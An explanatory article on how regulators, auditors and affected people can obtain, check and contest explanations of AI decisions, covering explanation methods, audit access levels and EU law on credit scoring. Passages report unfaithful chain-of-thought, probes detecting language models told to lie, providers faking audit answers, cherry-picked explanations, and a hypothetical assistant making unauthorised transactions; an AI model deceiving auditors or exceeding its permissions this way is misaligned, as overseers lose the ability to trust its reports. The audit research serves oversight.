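# Third-party access to AI explanations: how regulators, auditors and affected communities can probe and contest model decisions

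## Who reviews AI decisions, and what an explanation is

Third-party access to AI explanations is the ability of people outside the organisations that build and run an AI system to find out why it gave a particular output, check the explanation, and use it to contest a decision they believe is wrong. Banks, employers, insurers, schools and public agencies use these systems to score, rank and filter people, who often see only the result.

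AI decisions are hard to explain partly because of the mathematics. A deep neural network, one common kind of model, passes its inputs through several layers of calculation with thousands of adjustable numbers. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper on financial regulation, nobody can conclusively trace the network's output back to combinations of inputs. There are also commercial reasons. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms cited in the same paper, half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used because it came from another company, so they may be unable to explain its decisions to a customer who asks.

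### The parties

An affected person is someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of an AI system. Examples are a loan applicant and a courier whose account a delivery platform has blocked. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, and the provider is the one that builds it or puts it on the market. "Provider" and "deployer" are legal terms from the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The Act also uses "affected person", but does not define it in its list of definitions, *Article 3*.

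A bank that trains its own credit model is both provider and deployer. When the two are separate companies, the affected person deals with the deployer, but the provider has much of the knowledge about how the model works. The Act gives the affected person a right to an explanation from the deployer, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 86*.

Anyone else who examines the system from outside is an external reviewer. Regulators are public bodies with legal powers over companies. Auditors measure a system against a standard and report on it, sometimes under contract with the company they examine. Researchers choose their own questions and usually have no power to compel an answer. Community groups and unions act for people who share a complaint. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), guidance from the US government's telecommunications and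 information agency, lists workers and unions among those who need access, along with researchers, auditors and red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weak points). How much access reviewers need depends on what they want to find out.

The people who review AI decisions also want different things from an explanation. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), people affected by an AI system want to contest it or to get recourse, meaning a way to a better result next time. A loan officer who reads the system's score wants to know how far to trust it, and the bank's managers want to know whether the system complies with the law. Regulators and auditors want proof of that compliance, which takes rigorous documentation, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that such formality can conflict with the simplicity that end users look for. A researcher or a community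 group is more likely to ask about a pattern that no single refusal letter can show, such as whether a lender refuses people from one district more often than people elsewhere with the same finances.

The people who read explanations have often been the people who built the model. Interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that engineers and data scientists were the main consumers of explanations of single decisions, which they used to audit models before release. Drawing on earlier work on accountability, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argues in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* that conflicts of interest arise when the developer supplies the information, judges it, and decides what to do about it, and that nobody outside can force a change. Even academic lists of audiences can be narrow. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and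 Regulation* (2025) adopts a 2021 list of users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators, which has no obvious place for a university researcher or a tenants' association.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output (a "local" explanation) or of how it works in general (a "global" one). For a credit model, a local explanation identifies the inputs that drove one applicant's result, while a global one might rank the factors that matter most across all applicants. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, and that customers who have been refused mostly need local ones.

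Sources define the key terms inconsistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it. They note that NIST, the US standards institute, uses the two terms the other way round. A requirement for "explainable" AI in a policy document may therefore mean either.

A few models, such as small decision trees, need no separate explanation because a reader can follow their if-then rules. For the rest, deployers can offer several quite different kinds of explanation.

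The least technical kind of explanation is a plain statement of reasons, a short list of the main factors behind a decision. US credit law requires one when a lender refuses an application, as part of an adverse action notice. "Limited credit experience" is a typical entry. According to O'Shaughnessy, the rule is meant to let consumers improve their credit or correct errors, and to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. The lender must give the principal reasons accurately, but it does not have to describe exactly how each factor affected the application.

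Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs, relative to a chosen baseline such as the average applicant. The best-known method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). An insurer might turn SHAP's output into a message that driving history had a 40 per cent impact on a premium, vehicle type 30 per cent and location 20 per cent, an example that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. These percentages can change considerably with a different baseline, which such a message does not show.

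A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) introduced the idea to this field. In its example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 a year and adds that it would have approved an income of £45,000. The general form is that the system returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and would have returned *p*′ if those values had been *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with all other variables constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but what counts as small depends on how one measures distance. A single refusal can also have several true counterfactuals, such as one about income and another about debt.

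People infer more from counterfactual explanations than these guarantee. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank. Her lender refuses her and suggests that she raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and her income has changed. The counterfactual guarantees neither, because it describes only one hypothetical applicant, who matches her current profile in everything except the balance. If the model is sufficiently irregular, the lender could refuse her again.

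A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate another model so that people can inspect the simpler one instead. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a surrogate for a single decision. It makes small changes to the applicant's details, records the original model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them. A surrogate's usefulness depends on its fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, because a surrogate can be easy to understand and still describe the original model badly.

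Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is another candidate for an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it does not count as one without further checks, since a faithful explanation would have to identify the factors that caused the answer and correctly describe how they led to it. The paper cites an experiment in which testers slipped a suggested answer into the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025, acknowledged the hint only about 25 and 39 per cent of the time, respectively. The paper also mentions other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem. Still, if a benefits office forwards a chatbot's stated grounds for a refusal, the claimant receives another output of the model, which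 may or may not describe how the model reached its decision.

### Being told, checking and contesting

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) begins with a loan applicant whose lender cites "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". That reason may well satisfy the legal duty to explain, but there is very little she can do with it.

The deployer chooses what to disclose, so an applicant who wants to check the stated reason needs evidence that the deployer did not select. A lender may, for example, have wrongly counted a debt she has already paid off. Or its facts may be right, but its letter may misdescribe the model by leaving out the factor the model weighted most. Stewart lists three ways to find out: verifying the inputs and the processing, comparing the applicant's treatment with that of similar applicants, and testing the system with altered inputs to see how the result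 changes.

To contest a decision is to challenge whether it was correct or lawful, in order to change it. An explanation can be accurate even when the reason it gives is a bad one. For example, a lender may truthfully tell an applicant that it refused her because of her postcode, and she may object to the lender using her postcode at all. Using terms from earlier work, *Record Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. It adds that, in practice, nobody can contest an input or a rule that the organisation never recorded. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) treats it as an open question whether the explanation that helps someone decide to complain is also enough for the review that follows.

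Stewart compared the effects of explanations and evidence in 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. In four of the resolved cases, the challenger received a detailed explanation but the system stayed opaque throughout, and all four lost. Among challengers who obtained evidence about the system, the success rate was 94 per cent both for those given a detailed explanation and for those given none. These results are only suggestive, because four cases are very few, one person did all the coding, and two of the paper's tables disagree on how many resolved cases lacked evidence (eleven in one, thirteen in the other). Stewart also concedes that strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win, and thinks missing evidence is only one of five ways a challenge can fail.

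Recourse and contesting are easy to confuse because both can lead to a better decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes them by time, since recourse aims to change a future decision and contesting a past one. A rejected job applicant who is told that one more internship would have got her an interview can look for an internship, but she hasn't learned whether the employer should have rejected her. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes them by what each assumes. Someone who seeks recourse takes the decision as valid, while someone who contests it starts from the possibility that it is wrong.

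In their account, a refusal can be "wrong" in two senses. It is wrong in the stronger sense if the applicant would have repaid the loan. It is wrong in the weaker sense if her true details made repayment likely enough to meet the lender's own threshold, but bad data or a bad model hid this.

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, contest it and do better next time. The two 2026 papers express much less hope that counterfactuals help people contest decisions. An explanation might show, for example, that requesting a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chances. That is absurd, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that it points to an error in the model. But the error lies among applicants with details like hers and may not affect her own case, so a lender could admit the error and still refuse her the loan.

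The burden of proof makes this worse. Huang and Grote note that developers and deployers have to show that a model is reliable overall, whereas the person who contests a decision has to find the error in it herself. An explanation whose contents the deployer chose is poorly suited to helping her find it. Their remedy, which resembles Stewart's, is to let her submit a limited number of altered versions of her own application and see what the system returns. She could then test the factor she suspects, even if the lender did not mention it.

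### An invented example

The following lender, rule and applicant are invented. Real credit models are usually far more complicated, but anyone can check this one with a pencil. The lender computes

Score = 50 + income − debt ratio + 3 × years at address − 15 × missed payments

with income in thousands of euros a year and the debt ratio in per cent. It approves an application that scores 40 or more. One applicant has an income of 30, a debt ratio of 42, two years at her address and one missed payment:

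50 + 30 − 42 + (3 × 2) − (15 × 1) = 29

The lender refuses her.

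## Deciding what to establish and how much access it takes

A reviewer who takes up the refused applicant's case must first decide what to find out. Did the lender have her details right? Would a clean payment record really have got her the loan? Does the lender refuse people like her more often than others with the same finances? Each question requires different material, and a lender may readily hand over some of it but resist disclosing the rest.

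More access does not help if the question is vague. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recount the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, argued that COMPAS discriminated against Black defendants because its false positive rate (the share of people who did not reoffend but were rated high-risk) differed by race. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. A later analysis confirmed both claims. The two sides disagreed about which standard to apply, and access to the model's internals could not have settled that.

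An audit therefore needs a specific claim, a scope, and criteria for judging whether the evidence supports the claim, according to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026). For the lender, a testable claim might be that this year its refusal rate for applicants from one district was at most two percentage points higher than for applicants elsewhere with similar incomes and debts. Once the claim is that specific, the reviewer can work out what to ask for.

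| Question | What the reviewer needs | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Were this person's details right? | The inputs on record and her own documents | Whether the model weighs those details sensibly |
| What happened when the system decided? | Logs, the model version, interviews with the staff involved | How the system treats anyone else |
| Does the stated reason hold? | Queries with altered versions of her application, ideally with scores | Whether the company passed over a more awkward reason that was also true |
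| Does the system treat groups differently? | Decisions or query answers for many people, with each person's group | What causes the difference |
| Where does a difference come from? | Training data, code, documentation, interviews with developers | How the finished model behaves, unless someone also tests it |
| Did the company report the outputs honestly? | Scores and internal values, or another source for the same outputs | Whether the company altered the internal values too |

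Checking whether one person's details were correct requires the least access. The invented lender subtracted 15 points for a missed payment. If a bank statement shows that the applicant paid on time, her score should have been 44 and the lender should have approved her. To establish this, the reviewer needs the lender's record of her inputs and a rerun with the error corrected, but not access to the model's internals.

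Answering questions about a past decision depends on what records somebody kept. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine an AI assistant at a financial firm that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare its logs, the assistant's instructions and the record of the assistant's actions. The model's provider can check whether someone tampered with the training data. Outside investigators have only the harmful outputs, so their account is much less certain. They can save the inputs, outputs, times and version number, but they can no longer reproduce what happened if the provider updates the model without announcing it.

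### Levels of access

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing and computer security. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer or some of the model's intermediate values. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, all its intermediate values, its gradients (which show how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input or weight) and the ability to train it further. They use a separate category, outside-the-box access, for material about the system's development and use, such as code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

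The invented credit rule shows what each level of access adds. Suppose a reviewer wants to know how much the applicant's debt ratio matters. If the lender returns only yes-or-no answers, the reviewer has to try different ratios until the decision changes, which happens between 32 (a score of 39, refused) and 31 (a score of 40, approved). If the lender also returns the score, one altered application is enough to show that lowering the ratio from 42 to 41 raises the score from 29 to 30. A reviewer with white-box access can read the weight from the formula. In a more complicated model, the effect of debt may depend on the other inputs, so a single altered application may show the effect only for this applicant.

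The labels are less precise than they look. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" to mean access to logs, instructions and records of the system's actions, but not the model's weights. A company that deploys someone else's model typically has this access. Casper and colleagues' definition also covers an auditor who has output probabilities but no logs, so the company and the auditor could both have "grey-box" access without having any of the same material. It is safer for a reviewer to list the items needed than to request access by label.

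Sources also disagree about how much access each group usually gets. Vadlamani and colleagues list black-box access for outside researchers, civil society groups and users, grey-box access for trusted third-party auditors, and grey- or white-box access for regulators. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, however, treat an external regulator who arrives after an incident as the typical black-box investigator. In practice, a regulator's access depends heavily on its legal powers, and an independent auditor's access depends heavily on what it can negotiate.

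Material other than the trained model can mislead a reviewer who wants to know how a system behaves. *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, points out that the same training data can produce both a discriminatory hiring system and a fair one, depending on how the developer uses it. An untrained model is also a poor guide. When Twitter published its recommendation algorithm, readers learned that half of a user's content came from accounts the user followed, but they could not work out how the system would behave without the trained model. *Auditing AI* compares black-box testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts, and describes it as more than enough in many cases. The paper makes an exception for someone who contests a decision and may want to trace the developer's choices that led to it.

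### The 2024 case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues were less satisfied with black-box testing, although outside auditors of the leading AI models had mostly received black-box access when they wrote. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they easily miss rare failures. A developer who knows the tests can fix the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Explanation methods that alter the inputs and record the outputs can fail to identify which inputs cause a decision, and a dishonest company can exploit them to produce an innocent-looking explanation.

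They argued that white-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for flattery, but one who can see the values the chatbot computes internally can check whether they contain information about the user's politics. If no classifier can tell conservative users from liberal ones using those values, that is much stronger evidence that the chatbot will not flatter them in this way.

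The paper surveys earlier research and does not measure how much each added level of access improves an audit. Much of its evidence concerns attacks on general-purpose models, in which the auditor is looking for a rare bad output. Comparing a lender's refusal rates requires estimating averages, which is far easier to do from outside.

### Measuring what access buys

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this question experimentally. In three audit tasks, they varied the auditor's access, the number of queries or examples, and the computing power. The auditor was a "probe", a small neural network that receives whatever the access level allows and returns an estimate or a verdict. Computing power was the size of the probe, which ranged from about 500 to 200,000 adjustable numbers. The lowest access level provided only the model's answer.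 Higher levels added its score (or, for language models, word probabilities) and then its hidden layers, which are the intermediate values between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output.

For the fairness task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each classifier took five inputs, one of which indicated which of two groups a person belonged to. Using between 4 and 100 queries, the probe estimated the gap between the classifier's average predictions for the two groups. If a classifier approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.15, and an estimate of 0.20 has an error of 0.05. The study reports the average size of this error.

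More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 adjustable parameters. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough of them can calculate it without knowing how the model produced them. The charts behind the comparison show the best of 64 runs at each setting, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

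All of this assumes the outputs are genuine. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) notes that an auditor who has only a company's answers to queries depends on the company to answer honestly. Goyal and colleagues addressed this problem in their next task. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, simulated a company that sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and tested whether the probe could distinguish these false reports from honest ones.

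The measure here was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not measure the share of the probe's accusations that are correct. That share also depends on how common false reports are and how suspicious a case must look before the auditor objects.

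With only yes-or-no outputs, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the model's score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, but that average includes settings with a single query per model, in which every probe did badly. Queries beyond about 100 per model added little. The researchers suggest that the layer nearest the input helped because it retains information about the input that later layers have lost.

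So a regulator that suspects a company of false reporting has good reason to ask for more than decisions. Even internal values may not be enough, since the simulated company did not fabricate those and a real one might. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI developers. Higher levels require more access, extending to training processes, governance records and staff interviews. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the authors judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

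The lie-detection task used the real language models Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (sizes in billions of parameters). Each model had to say whether simple statements, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", were true, and was sometimes instructed to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model followed those instructions and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

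Access to one hidden layer raised the AUROC the most, by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored 0.98. With one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, it scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and word probabilities but no hidden layers. With the reply text alone, it scored 0.86.

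Results varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. For Qwen, the 100 transcripts with a hidden layer scored 0.98, compared with 0.88 for the 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers. For Gemma the two packages tied at 0.93, and for Mistral the 3,000 transcripts did better, 0.88 to 0.85. A rule that set the necessary access based on one model could therefore be wrong for another. Computing power hardly mattered, and even logistic regression, a standard statistical method with no hidden layers of its own, did about as well as the best probes.

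The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not been trained on. In these tests, models denied knowing the answers to dangerous questions, picked wrong answers to them, or misdescribed their own character. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When Llama and Mistral picked wrong answers, the AUROC was close to 0.5. Training on more transcripts made the probes with access to hidden layers slightly worse on average, possibly because these probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie.

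Lie detection is also of limited use for checking explanations. A chatbot that misstates why it recommended a refusal may not be lying in the study's sense, because its answer need not contradict anything it would otherwise say. Even a perfect lie detector would therefore not establish whether the stated reason was the real one.

Goyal and colleagues' results support Casper and colleagues' 2024 argument on false reports and, for familiar kinds of lie, on deception, but not on fairness gaps. To find fairness gaps, a reviewer with limited bargaining power may do better to ask for more queries than for the model's internals. However, two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers on synthetic data, and the deepest access tested was to the hidden layers. The study did not test weights, gradients, further training or company documents, on which much of the 2024 argument rests. A better method might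 also achieve higher scores with the same material.

### Access for checking explanations

None of those three tasks involved checking whether an explanation was true. Suppose a group of refused applicants pool their decision letters, each of which gives a reason. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) proved in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that such a group can often verify very little. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the applicant. To test the rule, the group needs other people's cases from that region. If the smallest region contains a fraction λ of the population, the number of cases the group needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

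These regions can be extremely small. In one constructed example with *d* inputs, a linear explanation for anyone in a certain third of the population either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the cases in its region or applies to a region that holds at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population. With 20 inputs, that is about one person in 1.2 billion. Models with few inputs are much easier to check. The theorem does not cover SHAP, and it assumes that the group cannot choose its cases. A reviewer who can submit altered applications can make them very similar to the applicant's own, so even a modest number of queries is valuable.

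Even complete access to the model may not reveal that a company has picked a convenient explanation. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe a company that claims to report whichever counterfactual changes the fewest details, but avoids any that changes sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who has the model, the code and the stated rule finds no sign of the deception in ten cases, but among 100 cases, eight expose it. When the auditor did not know the random settings used to generate the explanations, ordinary variation could hide the selection entirely. Auditors who had only the explanations had practically no chance of detecting it. The paper recommends standard, reproducible procedures for generating explanations over attempts to catch selective ones afterwards.

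Explanations can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs. *XAudit* (2022) reports a significant drop in the average number in its experiments, but it leaves incorrect explanations to future work. A reviewer who cannot assume an explanation is honest has to use some queries to check it. If those queries test only the factors named in the explanation, a company can safely leave out the one it wants to hide. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied this problem with five language models and recommends choosing a small share of the checks without regard to what the explanation reports. This removes the incentive to omit a factor without increasing the total number of checks. If a lender's letter mentions only debt, for example, the reviewer would also change the postcode in a few of the test applications.

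## Requesting an explanation in the European Union

The applicant in the invented example scored 29, needed 40 and was refused. If she lives in the European Union, she can demand an explanation under several laws, but each has its own conditions, and some apply to a company other than the one that refused her.

The oldest of these laws is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 lets anyone ask a "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, for a copy of the data it holds about them. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions under Article 22. That article covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, and allows them only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

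The second law is the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. The third is the AI Act.

| Right | Trigger | Who must answer | What the person can get | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The controller, which may be a credit bureau | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences | Trade secrets and other people's data can limit the answer, but cannot justify withholding everything |
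| GDPR Article 22(3) | The same kind of decision, where it rests on a contract or explicit consent | The controller | Human intervention, a chance to state her view, and a right to contest | If a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards |
| Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | Credit outside the Directive, such as mortgages |
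| AI Act Article 86 | A decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Critical infrastructure; restrictions in other laws; cases where EU law already gives the right |

The word "solely" makes the GDPR right narrower than the Directive's. If a loan officer weighs a score against other evidence and then refuses the loan, the lender can argue that the decision was not solely automated. The Directive's right applies if the assessment involved automated processing. The Directive is therefore the simpler basis for a request to the lender about an ordinary consumer loan refused in December 2026. It takes effect through national law, so the applicant has to cite her own country's version.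 The duty to explain falls on the lender, which may know little about a score it bought from a credit bureau.

Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply to credit scoring at all, because its third paragraph excludes cases where other EU law already provides the right. This is convincing for ordinary consumer loans but less so for mortgages, since the Directive does not cover them and the paragraph excludes Article 86 only "to the extent" that another law provides the same right. Article 86 is likely to matter most outside lending, for example when a recruiter rejects someone on a system's recommendation but makes the final decision personally.

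### Whether Article 86 can be used yet

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes the AI Act's text online, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date of Article 86. A few days before that date, the EU postponed much of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council (2026). The amendment delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. It does not mention Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that obligations the amendment does not address keep their original dates. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since August 2026.

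However, Article 86 covers only decisions based on a high-risk system, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in Section 1 and therefore postponed. A claimant could argue that Annex III already names the systems, but that list alone does not determine which ones are high-risk, because Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk.

The amended Article 111(2) also exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless a system's design changes significantly after that date. A lender that installed its scoring model in 2025 could therefore still owe nobody an Article 86 explanation in 2028 if it leaves the design unchanged. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another law firm's guide, notes that the amendment does not define how large a change must be. Providers and deployers of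 systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The better reading is that Article 86 is in force but will have no practical effect before 2 December 2027, and for many existing systems not even then. The operative text of this grace period refers to "operators", not only providers. A court might still decide that the legislature never meant to excuse deployers from explaining their decisions, because the amendment's preamble explains the grace period mainly as extra time for providers, who have to redesign and certify products. But a preamble cannot override the operative text. A claimant can cite Article 86 as an additional ground, but she should not base her request on it.

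The GDPR may change as well. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment is part of a wider package that the Commission published on 19 November 2025. The package also proposed letting controllers refuse, or charge for, access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. Another proposal would reword Article 22 so that a company could automate a decision about a contract even if a person could have made it. Regulation 2026/1744 contains neither change and leaves Articles 15 and 22 as they were. The GDPR proposals are in a separate bill, which would give companies a new ground for refusing requests if it became law, so its status is worth checking before preparing one.

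### Whom to ask

The invented lender calculates its own score, so the applicant should write to the lender. Real lenders often buy scores from a credit bureau, which for years meant that nobody would explain a refusal. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary on German credit scoring, describes this problem with SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. The bank told the customer that the score came from SCHUFA, and SCHUFA replied that it supplied only a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

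The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. When a bank relies on the score this way, the bureau can no longer avoid the duty to explain by saying that the bank made the decision.

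The judgment left two problems. It did not specify how much the bureau must disclose, and a customer must establish that the bank relied heavily on the score even though she cannot see how the bank reached its decision. The CJEU took up the first problem in 2025, and national courts took up the second in 2026.

### What an adequate answer contains

The 2025 case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the logic. The bureau appealed, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little except that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

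Although CK had won, the bureau sent her no further information, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that she had already received enough. She then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert. The expert said she should get the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the bureau had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check all this, the bureau should also provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court also noticed that the information the bureau had sent CK showed very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

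The Vienna court asked the CJEU what Article 15(1)(h) requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), the CJEU answered that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand, and let her see which of her data the bureau used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow either. A company cannot refuse on the grounds that its system is too complicated to explain.

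For credit scoring, the court added that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, meaning one that tells the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

The invented lender could meet this standard in a few sentences. It could tell the applicant that her income of €30,000, her debt ratio of 42 per cent, her two years at her address and her one missed payment gave her 29 points when she needed 40. It could add that, with everything else unchanged, she would have scored 44 without the missed payment or exactly 40 with a debt ratio of 31 per cent. If the lender wrote only that it "considers a range of factors, including payment history", she would not learn what happened in her case.

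The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation of some other calculation. The CJEU told the Vienna court that if the bureau had sent the phone company a different profile from the one it showed CK, she could demand the profile it sent as part of her own data. The bureau would also have to explain why the two results differed.

The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, though. CK's case had raised the question of whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can check it. The court required the explanation to describe what really happened, and it confirmed that CK may see her own data to check their accuracy. But it gave her no general right to the formula or to other people's scores, so she may need a regulator, a court or technical tests to find out whether the explanation she received is true.

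Górski argues that even a correct technical explanation gives consumers too little, and that the right should include a legal justification for the decision. A lender would then have to explain how many points it deducted for a missed payment and why it was entitled to count that payment. The Consumer Credit Directive supplies a standard for such a justification, since it limits credit assessments to relevant and accurate information about a person's finances. The CJEU's judgment does not require this justification, so an applicant who wants to know why a factor was legitimate should ask separately.

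### When the company claims a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when that access would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that this rule was incompatible with the GDPR, because the right to an explanation must be weighed against the company's interest in secrecy in each case, and a national law cannot fix the result in advance.

It also required a company that believes its explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about others, to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the applicant may see. The authority or court can order full or partial disclosure, but the company's interests cannot justify refusing all information. Members and staff of a supervisory authority have a duty of professional secrecy, which makes it harder for a company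 to argue that the authority should not see the material.

The company therefore cannot decide for itself whether its secret outweighs the applicant's rights. But the applicant may have to argue about a document she cannot read. The Vienna court had asked what procedural rights a person has in that position, and the CJEU did not list any. Her protection depends largely on how carefully the authority examines the material and on the safeguards it uses, such as redaction.

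### Who must prove that the score was decisive

These rights do not help someone who cannot establish that an automated decision took place. On 11 June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, overturned a ruling in favour of a claimant for this reason. He had asked a credit bureau for information in April 2021. The lower court had found that a mail-order company requested his score in April 2019 and that a poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by instalments or invoice, but it had not found that the company refused him anything.

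The bureau's lawyers asked whether it was enough that their client might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that it was not. The lower court had to identify an actual decision about this man, determine whether the score had strongly influenced it, and establish how it affected him. The court could not rely instead on the fact that the bureau's customers generally treat its scores as important.

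On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, addressed four cases in which the claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated their scores. SCHUFA had written to each claimant in 2023. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the letters listed the data it held and the scores it had sent to customers in the previous twelve months, with a default risk for each type of data.

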